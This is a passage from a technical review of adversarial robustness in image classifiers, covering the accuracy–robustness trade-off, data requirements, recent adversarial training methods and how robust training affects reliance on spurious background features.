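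The training results fit this view. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave Yang and colleagues' network 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on the training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images. Ordinary training gave 100% clean accuracy on the training images and 93.8% on the test images. The network was therefore large enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but it did not generalise well to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a different kind of network, whose scores by design cannot change faster than the input, and also stresses the amount of training data.

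Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. This closed about half of the gap in clean accuracy between the TRADES network and an ordinary network with dropout, which reached 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of the most robust TRADES network by 3.7 points, but its clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points to 84.7%, nine points below ordinary training. All these tests used ten-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

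### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a task in which one example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for high robust accuracy. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs with d features:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

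The learner is not given θ*, but it can estimate it by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. It can then use the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A classifier with θ* as its weights is almost never wrong, even against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25, so the data do not create a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. A learner with a single example gets θ* plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, which gives about 42% of the weights the wrong sign. Its clean accuracy is still above 99.9%, because the errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel out. But an attacker moves every feature against its weight, so the errors add up and accuracy falls to about 47%. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise to make robust accuracy nearly perfect as well.

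In general, the number of examples n that robust accuracy requires lies, up to constants, between these limits:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\lesssim\; n \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With fewer training examples than the lower limit, no learning method achieves much more than 50% accuracy under attack, however much computing power it has. If the maximum perturbation size stays fixed, a hundred times as many features require roughly ten times as many examples.

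The number of training examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change any feature's sign, so a classifier that first rounds each feature back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and again needs only one example. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that MNIST is easy for this reason, since most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a thresholding layer to their network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for a given robust accuracy, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

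In their experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images including its extra set, clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did, as predicted. A shortage of data accounts for low robust accuracy, but the loss of clean accuracy needs a separate explanation.

### How robust training can lower clean accuracy when no conflict exists

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, illustrated that argument with an example in which a single predictor is best for both goals. The input is a number x, and the correct output is x rounded to the nearest whole number. The training outputs also contain some noise. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers. The attacker can move an input by a fixed amount smaller than one half, which never changes the correct output. The ideal predictor is therefore a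 staircase that is flat around every whole number.

With few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line. The line is correct even at whole numbers missing from the training set, and the inputs between whole numbers, where it is wrong, are rare. Robust training cannot fit a line because its output has to stay flat around each training point. It fits a staircase to the training points instead, and makes errors where points are missing. In simulations, robust training had a higher clean error than ordinary training when the sample was small. With 25,000 examples, which covered every whole number, it had the lower error because it also handled the rare inputs correctly. The loss function is convex, so training could not get stuck in a poor local solution, and only the shortage of examples can explain the higher error in small samples.

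Robust training does not always require a more complicated predictor. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a case where the correct output was the same for every input. A flat line was both the simplest predictor and a robust one, and robust training helped at every sample size.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that the gap widened with more images from the same dataset. The two groups also disagree about MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues measured a small gain in clean accuracy from adversarial training, which they attribute to a better choice of starting weights. They extrapolate that more data would close the gap on CIFAR-10, but their experiment also ended at the full dataset.

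If a shortage of examples is the problem, unlabelled ones may be enough to solve it. Robust self-training works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a larger set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network robustly on both sets.

In the staircase example, a straight line fitted to a few points gives the right output at every whole number. Adding 1,000 unlabelled points brought the clean error of robust training close to that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues (2019) found that robust self-training with additional images improved both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training. The additional images seem to be essential, because when Yang and colleagues ran a version of the method on only the labelled images, clean accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points over adversarial training and robust accuracy fell by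 1.8 to 3.9 points.

### Attacks that stay on the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) use the data manifold to explain why robust training should need so many more images. The manifold is the small part of the space of all possible pixel values in which real images lie. They created a dataset, FONTS, in which a program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. Because the program generates every image from a few settings, the manifold is known exactly.

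An ordinary attack on such an image leaves the manifold. When the group searched for the closest point on the manifold to an attacked image, they almost always got the original image back. They also built an on-manifold attack, which changes the settings instead of the pixels, for example by rotating a letter slightly until the network misreads it. The resulting image could have appeared in the dataset, so the network's mistake is an ordinary test error that the attacker deliberately searched for.

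With more training images, ordinary networks made fewer test errors and withstood on-manifold attacks better, but their resistance to pixel attacks hardly changed. Higher clean accuracy therefore did not make them more fragile. Training with on-manifold examples raised clean accuracy, especially when training images were few. For real datasets, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold with generative models, and the benefit was smaller where the approximation was poor.

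A network trained against pixel attacks must also learn to handle noise patterns that never occur in real images. On FONTS, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the clean accuracy of ordinary training. This is direct evidence that more data can remove the loss of clean accuracy, but only for simple synthetic letters. Half of the images used in the adversarial training were also unaltered, which makes high clean accuracy easier to reach.

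Stutz et al. and Raghunathan et al. object that the attacker in Tsipras et al.'s theorem can change an input's true label, since even an observer who knew the distribution perfectly would usually choose the other class after the attack. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a model of image attacks with the usual perturbation limits.

### Whether the definition of robustness is at fault

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* carries this objection over to the training loss. In adversarial training, the network has to assign the original label to every image within the budget. Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 90%, and that it falls to 60% for a blurrier version within the budget. A network that reports exactly these probabilities is right about both images, but the usual robust loss penalises it for being less certain about the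 second. The true probabilities are then not the best solution, and training moves the network away from them. The 2022 paper proposes a self-consistent robust error, SCORE, which compares the prediction for each changed image with the true probabilities for that same image:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(y\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)$$

Here D measures how far the network's probabilities p_θ are from the true probabilities p. If the two match everywhere, the error is zero with or without an attack.

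The new definition removes the conflict for a learner with unlimited data. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities for the changed images, so training has to approximate them. The definition also matters less when the true probabilities vary little within the budget, and they should hardly vary at all for clear photographs and a budget of 8/255.

Tests by another group do not show that SCORE removes the trade-off. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Compared with standard adversarial training, SCORE raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.7% but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.4% to 32.7%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it lowered both. The group was proposing a competing method and may not have tuned SCORE as carefully as its inventors would.

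### Whether robust classifiers have to be more complex

The staircase is more complicated than the straight line, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposes that this is the general pattern. On this view, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but simple classifiers cannot represent it. Morris and colleagues summarise the supporting result as an inequality that holds for all linear classifiers on one particular task:

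$$R_{\text{rob}} + (R_{\text{nat}})^{\gamma} \ge 1 \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

If γ were ½, for instance, a linear classifier with 1% clean error would have at least 90% robust error.

Limited network size cannot fully explain the conflict on CIFAR-10, because Raghunathan and colleagues report an adversarially trained network with 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and under attack. Training may still fail to find a complex solution that the network could represent. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example with constructed data. Some features separate two classes into five alternating bands and others into seven, and the seven-band features are harder to learn. Adversarial training used only the five-band features when the attack was limited to small changes to the inputs. When larger changes were allowed, a perfectly robust classifier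 existed but had to combine both kinds of feature, and adversarial training reached only 50% clean and robust accuracy, no better than guessing.

More recent evidence comes from image networks that researchers adjusted to favour simpler or more complex functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that more complex functions were usually more robust to attacks, but not usually more accurate on shifted data. If that holds generally, the two goals may call for different degrees of complexity. However, the robustness pattern appeared under PGD and similar gradient attacks, and not under Pixle, the only attack in the study that did not use gradients. Gradient masking may therefore have contributed to the apparent robustness.

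Limited data is also a problem for flexible classifiers. The theorem by Morris and colleagues, which limits how far robustness moves the best decision boundary, has a finite-sample version that requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where d is the number of dimensions and C lies between 1.5 and 3. With ten dimensions and a budget ε of 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. This sample size is sufficient rather than necessary, and real images may need far fewer examples if they lie near a low-dimensional manifold. But the theorem as it stands gives no practical assurance that training can find the accurate robust classifier.

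### Changes to the training procedure

If imperfect training causes the conflict, a better procedure should raise both clean and robust accuracy without new data. Three recent methods attempt this.

Generalist, the method of Wang, Mo and colleagues, separately trains one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on adversarial ones, each with its own training settings. It keeps a running average of their weights and, later in training, copies this average back into both networks every few epochs (passes through the training data). The final model is the average, so it is no larger than a single network.

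Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduced RAAT in *Robust Alignment*. They studied training images close to the decision boundary, defined as correctly classified images whose classification an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or omitting the training attack on these images hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks near the boundary therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness, so RAAT uses a weaker attack there. It also blends attacked versions of two altered copies of an image, and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same mixture of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

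DPLS, by Lee and colleagues, deals with images that networks often get wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. DPLS keeps these images and trains the network to be less certain about harder ones.

The table compares each method on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training by the same group, at a budget of 8/255.

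| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | ResNet-18 | 84.3% → 89.1% | 44.4% → 46.1% | AutoAttack |
| Generalist | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% → 91.0% | 46.1% → 52.9% | AutoAttack |
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% | AutoAttack |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% → 87.5% | 51.0% → 51.8% | AutoAttack |
| DPLS | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.2% → 87.1% | 51.8% → 54.0% | A³ |

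Generalist raised both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but its baseline was weak. Standard adversarial training of a nearly identical wide network reached 51.0% robust accuracy in the RAAT experiments, compared with 46.1% for Generalist's baseline. Against the stronger baseline, Generalist gained about two points of robustness instead of seven. For ResNet-18, its robust accuracy was slightly below the RAAT group's baseline. The weak baseline less easily explains the gain in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the larger ResNet-50 went from 64.0% to 65.5% clean accuracy and from 35.0% to 35.9% robust accuracy. Ordinary training of the same architecture usually gives about 76% clean accuracy.

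RAAT's gains are smaller. Clean and robust accuracy both rose for ResNet-18, but for the wide network the change in clean accuracy was well within the variation between runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 51.7%.

DPLS mainly improves robustness. Lee and colleagues tested it with A³, another strong attack, rather than standard AutoAttack. On SVHN, DPLS appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but under A³ it rose only from 35.2% to 42.0%, so much of the apparent gain was probably gradient masking. Clean accuracy stayed about the same in most tests, although with TRADES on CIFAR-100 it rose by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 1.6.

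None of the three groups' comparison tables includes an ordinarily trained network. As a rough baseline, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.2% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained wide network on CIFAR-10. Generalist's wide network is about four points below that, and those of RAAT and DPLS are about eight points below. Better training has therefore recovered only part of the lost clean accuracy.

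The work on hard images also gives some support to the view that the conflict lies in the data. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images of CIFAR-10. Ordinary training reached 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as high as with the 10,000 easiest images. Adversarial training reached 19.9% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy of 8.7% was below the 10% that guessing would give. The group's explanation is that hard images contain fragile features but no robust ones, so a network trained to be robust can only memorise them. If so, learning from these images necessarily trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A larger dataset might still help the network find robust features in those images that it cannot pick out from so few examples.

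Wang, Mo and colleagues also tested Generalist on corrupted images without an adversarial attack. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the wide network's accuracy rose from 74.8% with standard adversarial training to 79.3% with Generalist, and on the CIFAR-100 equivalent it rose from 42.1% to 50.6%. Clean accuracy rose by similar amounts, 3.7 and 8.9 points, so the improvement may reflect a generally better classifier rather than specific resistance to corruption.

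## The view that robust training increases reliance on spurious features

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that robust training does harm on shifted data that clean accuracy does not reveal. In their view, a network trained to resist attacks relies more on spurious features such as backgrounds, and therefore loses more accuracy when those features stop matching the label.

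Training that discourages a network from using fragile features could leave it more dependent on spurious features that are not fragile. The water behind a bird is one example, since an attacker limited to small changes to the image can hardly turn it into land. Some earlier papers suggested the opposite, that networks are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious correlations.

### The loss under attack in linear regression

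Moayeri and colleagues start with a model that predicts a number rather than a class. The features X are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and the label is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{*}\rangle + W$$

where W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ* are zero for every spurious feature, so spurious features carry no information about the label beyond what the core features already give. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds θ* and ignores them.

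A model with weights θ makes the error r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the error changes by ⟨δ, θ⟩. For an attacker limited to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, the largest possible change is ε‖θ‖_q, where the dual norm q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can choose the sign that makes the error worse, so the worst squared error for one input is

$$\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The error r is Gaussian with mean zero. If σ² is its variance, which is also the average squared error without an attack, then the average of |r| is c₁σ with c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80. Expanding the square, averaging and regrouping gives

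$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\sigma + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$$

$$\sigma^2 = (\theta-\theta^{*})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{*}) + \sigma_w^2$$

The loss is convex in θ. It resembles the formula by Mehrabi and colleagues for an attacker who may move some inputs further than others, but here the limit is the same for every input.

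### Why an ℓ2 attack favours using both features

Suppose the label equals a single core feature with variance 1, plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and a spurious feature is an exact copy of the core one. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and (½, ½), which use both equally, are then equally accurate without an attack. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, their losses differ:

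$$(1,0):\quad 0.36 \times 0.01 + (0.08 + 0.5 \times 1)^2 \approx 0.34$$

$$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12):\quad 0.36 \times 0.01 + (0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.71)^2 \approx 0.19$$

If all the weight is on one feature, the attacker uses the whole budget on that feature and moves the prediction by 0.5. Splitting the weight forces the attacker to split the budget too, which reduces the largest possible change to 0.35.

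Splitting the weight between the two features increases error when their correlation breaks. If the copy becomes independent of the core feature at test time but keeps its variance, the squared error of the model with weights (½, ½) rises from 0.01 to 0.51, even without an attack. The model that uses only the core feature still has an error of 0.01.

An exact copy is a special case, since both sets of weights perform equally well under ordinary training. But robust training still favours using the spurious feature when its correlation with the core one is only 0.9, even though ordinary training then gives it no weight. Under the same attack, weights of (0.7, 0.25) give a loss of about 0.26, whereas the best weights that exclude the spurious feature give 0.32. The error without an attack rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, and it reaches 0.16 if the correlation disappears. Robustness therefore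 reduces accuracy slightly on the training distribution and much more on the shifted one.

The theorem gives only the formula for the loss, so Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically, with two core and three spurious features, to see how much the best weights rely on the spurious ones. They measured the spurious features' share of the squared weights, which grew with the attack budget for both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the changes to all features, and the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest weight. A large budget therefore pushes all the weights towards the same size, and the spurious share levels off at three fifths because three of the five features are spurious.

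The group also trained some models on all five features and others on only the two core ones, then broke the spurious correlations to varying degrees. The models trained on all five were consistently more vulnerable to this shift, even when their error had been lower before it.

### ℓ∞ attacks and the scale of a feature

An ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to ε, so splitting the weight between two features does not weaken the attack. The attack's effect depends on the dual norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. This sum is 1 for both (1, 0) and (½, ½), and both have a loss of about 0.34 at ε = 0.5. If the spurious feature is an imperfect copy of the other feature with the same variance, using it only adds error.

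This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. Suppose it is three times the core feature. A weight of ⅓ is then enough to predict the label from it, and the weights (0, ⅓) have a loss of only about 0.06, because the attacker's change of 0.5 is now small compared with the feature's usual variation. The best model relies on the spurious feature, and if that feature becomes independent of the label, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 2.01. With an ℓ2 attack, a spurious copy gets some weight at any scale. If the copy is a third the size of the core feature, for instance, the smallest weights that give the same predictions are (0.9, 0.3).

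Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derive the same dual-norm expression for a finite training set. They show that ℓ2 adversarial training resembles ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights and tends to spread weight over correlated features. ℓ∞ training resembles the Lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. On data with ten variables from 442 diabetes patients, the ℓ∞ solutions were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso. Neither penalty depends on whether a feature is core or spurious. The Lasso tends to keep features that predict well with small weights, and these may include a large-scale spurious feature.

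Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. This reasonably describes a bird and its background, but not an object's colour and shape. The theory also describes the best weights given unlimited data. In the theory, ordinary training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them or leave it at zero. Real networks use backgrounds even without adversarial training, so adversarial training could also reduce that reliance.

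### Tests on ImageNet networks

The group tested the prediction on twenty networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. These networks covered two architectures, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The group compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures.

The first comparison used two shifted datasets, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. The corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as noise and blur, affect both object and background and leave the link between them intact, while ObjectNet breaks that link. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy across the networks. On ObjectNet, this fraction was lower for the adversarially trained networks, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to greater reliance on spurious features.

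Dividing by clean accuracy is only a rough correction. In the earlier example of effective robustness, ordinary networks with 80% and 90% clean accuracy keep 0.84 and 0.88 of that accuracy on shifted images, although neither has any effective robustness. A lower fraction may therefore reflect only lower clean accuracy. ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in more than backgrounds. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found that cropping ObjectNet images to the object raised accuracy by about 10–15%, but accuracy remained well below that on ImageNet.

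Four other tests measured reliance on backgrounds or other spurious regions more directly:

| Test | Measure | ℓ2 models | ℓ∞ models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Background gap larger than with ordinary training | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds larger than with ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to the object relative to the background | fell as the budget grew | fell |
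| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to core regions relative to spurious ones | fell as the budget grew | no consistent fall |

The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when random backgrounds replaced matching ones, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the researchers compared birds on their usual backgrounds with birds on the opposite ones. In both tests, the gaps generally grew with the budget.

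The last two tests add noise to different regions of an image. A larger drop in accuracy from noise on the background, relative to noise on the object, indicates that the network relies more on the background. The scores are normalised because some networks withstand noise better overall. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes, whereas Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the ℓ∞ result differs between the two datasets because of scale. With ten very different classes, an attacker must make a large change to a background before it suggests another class, but with 1,000 classes a small change may be enough. This fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds in either dataset.

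The group also tested wider ResNet-50 networks and five other architectures, and found similar results for ℓ2 training. For the wide network with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the background gap on ImageNet-9 was 50% larger than with ordinary training. But ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some of the wide networks. The group notes that its theory can explain why an ℓ∞-trained model ignores a spurious feature, but not why it would use the feature less than an ordinary model does.

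### A spurious colour that helps under attack

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested whether a spurious feature can itself make a network more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising all the values in one colour channel by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the most strongly biased version, they made 95% of the images from five classes redder and 95% of those from the other five greener, and swapped the colours for the remaining 5% in each group. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions with different degrees of bias, using ordinary training, and attacked each network on test images with the same bias as its training images.

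A stronger correlation between colour and class raised clean accuracy, but it raised robust accuracy by more. The difference in accuracy between the most and least biased versions was up to four times as large under attack as without one. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

The scale condition may explain this. A tint of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so an attacker with a typical budget of 8 cannot turn a red tint into a green one. The colour can help to rule out half of the classes even when an attacker has disturbed the other features, although it cannot identify a class on its own.

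On ImageNet-9, the group fine-tuned networks on images with either matching or random backgrounds, then tested each network on images of the same kind. Matching backgrounds again raised accuracy, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack than without one.

These results contradict the general claim that spurious correlations cause adversarial vulnerability. They do not show how heavily adversarially trained networks rely on spurious features in ordinary photographs. The benefit also depends on the correlation still holding in the test data.

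### Lower clean accuracy and frozen features

The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on clean images. ResNet-50's accuracy was 75.8% with ordinary training, 56.1% with an ℓ2 budget of 5, and 54.5% with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Moayeri and colleagues note that this lower accuracy can hide reliance on backgrounds, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose.

Networks can have large background gaps without adversarial training. Among the ordinary ImageNet networks in *Noise or Signal*, a small MobileNet with 67.9% clean accuracy had a gap of 13.6 points, while the most accurate network, at 80.0%, had a gap of 7.8 points. MobileNet's gap was 19.5% of its accuracy on matching backgrounds, slightly more than the 18.9% for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the largest ℓ2 budget. Clean accuracy is not the only influence, since two ordinary networks with clean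 accuracies of 77.2% and 77.6% had gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points.

The ImageNet-9 results suggest that lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the larger background gaps. At each of the five budget levels, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks had roughly the same clean accuracy, yet larger gaps were much more common among the ℓ2 networks. At least three of the four networks with the two smallest ℓ2 budgets also had larger gaps than their ordinary counterparts, although they had lost only 1.7 to 4.3 points of clean accuracy. But each combination of architecture, norm and budget had only one network, so the smaller differences could be variation between training runs.

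In the Waterbirds test, the group froze each network's feature extractor and trained only a new last layer on the biased training images. This kept the extractor adversarially robust, but it means a larger gap could come from either the features or how the last layer weighs them.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show how much the weighting of features can matter. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, accuracy rose to 93.7%, almost as high as for a network trained on balanced data. With the same change, even a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight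 to the backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer on images without the spurious correlation greatly improved accuracy for the rare groups.

The same retraining could show whether adversarially trained extractors have poorer bird features. If the gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks disappeared after the last layer was retrained on balanced data, the difference would lie in how that layer weights the features. RIVAL10 also required a new last layer, but ImageNet-9 did not, because the group converted the original ImageNet predictions into ImageNet-9's nine categories. The ImageNet-9 results are therefore better evidence that adversarial training itself increases reliance on backgrounds.

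### When ℓ∞ perturbations may help

A variant of adversarial training can slightly reduce reliance on backgrounds. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) use one perturbation for a whole group of training images rather than a separate one for each. A shared perturbation mainly affects what the images have in common, which is more likely to be grass or water than the exact shape of an object. They trained models on ImageNet-9 images with matching backgrounds and tested them on images with random backgrounds. Their method reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training.

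In January 2026, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, replied to Moayeri and colleagues with an analysis of when separate perturbations for each input can help too. They consider two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two groups of features:

$$z_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_1, \Sigma_1), \qquad z_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(a\,\mu_2, \Sigma_2), \qquad P(a = y) = \zeta$$

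The core features z₁ always follow the label. The spurious features z₂ follow an attribute a, such as the background, which matches the label with probability ζ in training and half the time in the balanced test data. The separability of each group of features is

$$m_i = \mu_i^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i$$

which is large when the two values of the label or attribute are far apart compared with the noise.

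In adversarial training, the attack changes whenever the model does, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Perturb every training input against this fixed classifier.
3. Fit a second classifier to the perturbed data.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two classifiers on clean, balanced test data.

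An ℓ∞ perturbation moves every feature by the same amount ε against the label. To see what this does, take one core and one spurious feature, each with a noise variance of 1, and let ε be 0.1. Solving for the best linear classifiers gives these results for two cases:

| | Moderate bias, features equally separable | Strong bias, spurious feature more separable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the spurious feature matches the label, ζ | 70% | 95% |
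| Means μ₁ and μ₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Spurious weight divided by core weight | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.89 → 1.26 |
| Accuracy on balanced test data | 83.1% → 83.4% | 63% → 58% |

With moderate bias, the spurious feature points the wrong way in 30% of the training examples. On average, it therefore points towards the correct label by only 0.4, and the perturbation removes a quarter of that. The core feature loses only a tenth of its average of 1, so the second classifier relies on it more. When the bias is strong and the spurious feature is more separable, that feature's average is 1.8. The perturbation removes only about 6% of it, compared with a tenth for the core feature, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

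Wang and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. ℓ∞ perturbations improve balanced accuracy over a broad range of separabilities when bias is moderate, but when bias is strong they help only if the core features are more separable than the spurious ones. They find no consistent improvement from ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it most weakens the feature that the classifier already relies on most.

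These findings are compatible with the regression example by Moayeri and colleagues. In that example, ordinary training gives the spurious feature no weight, so an attack cannot reduce it. Here the core features are noisy, so even ordinary training makes some use of the spurious ones. The analysis also uses a much smaller budget of 0.01, for features whose means lie between 0.5 and 3. This analysis could help explain why ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce background reliance in some of the wide ResNets.

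But the 2026 experiments use only linear classifiers and synthetic data with two Gaussian features. Standard adversarial training gave results in them similar to those of the two-stage proxy. The group acknowledges that separability is hard to measure in real images, so it is not known which of its cases applies to birds and their backgrounds.

The calculations also do not distinguish a feature's separability from its scale, which matters in the regression model. Multiplying a feature and its noise by ten leaves its separability unchanged, but makes an ℓ∞ attack with a fixed budget ten times weaker relative to that feature. Wang and colleagues kept the noise variance at 1, so a more separable feature always had a larger mean.

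## The view that robust training helps on shifted data

An attacker who changes every image in a test set turns it into a sample from a slightly different distribution. A network that withstands every attack up to a given size should therefore also withstand every natural shift of that size. Researchers who take this view have proved guarantees for nearby distributions and have used adversarial perturbations to raise accuracy on shifted data. However, most of their perturbations are weaker than standard attacks or of a different kind.

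### A guarantee for nearby distributions

The guarantee needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their ∞-Wasserstein distance W∞ is at most r if one can pair every image from one with an image from the other so that no pixel value differs by more than r within a pair. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, show that

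$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r} R_P(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r} f(\theta,\,x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here P₀ is the training distribution, f(θ, x) is the loss of a network with weights θ on image x, and R_P is its average loss on distribution P. Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal because the worst nearby distribution is the one an attacker creates by moving each image to its worst permitted position. The relation between images and labels has to stay the same.

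The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If a classifier's true robust accuracy is 46% at a budget of 8/255, it will be right at least 46% of the time on any distribution made by changing the original images by at most 8/255. But an ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy may do much better than 46% on a mild natural shift, because the changes were not chosen to fool it. A better worst-case guarantee therefore does not imply higher accuracy on a particular shift.

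A second result covers training on a finite sample. Suppose that, averaged over n training images, the loss changes by at most κ when an attacker may move each pixel value by 2r. With probability at least 1 − q, the worst loss on nearby distributions then differs from the training loss by no more than

$$\kappa + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/q)}{n}}$$

where M is the largest possible loss, d the number of values in an image, and D the largest ℓ1 distance between two images. A more robust network has a smaller κ, and more data shrink the second term. Unlike many bounds of this type, the expression does not grow with the size of the network.

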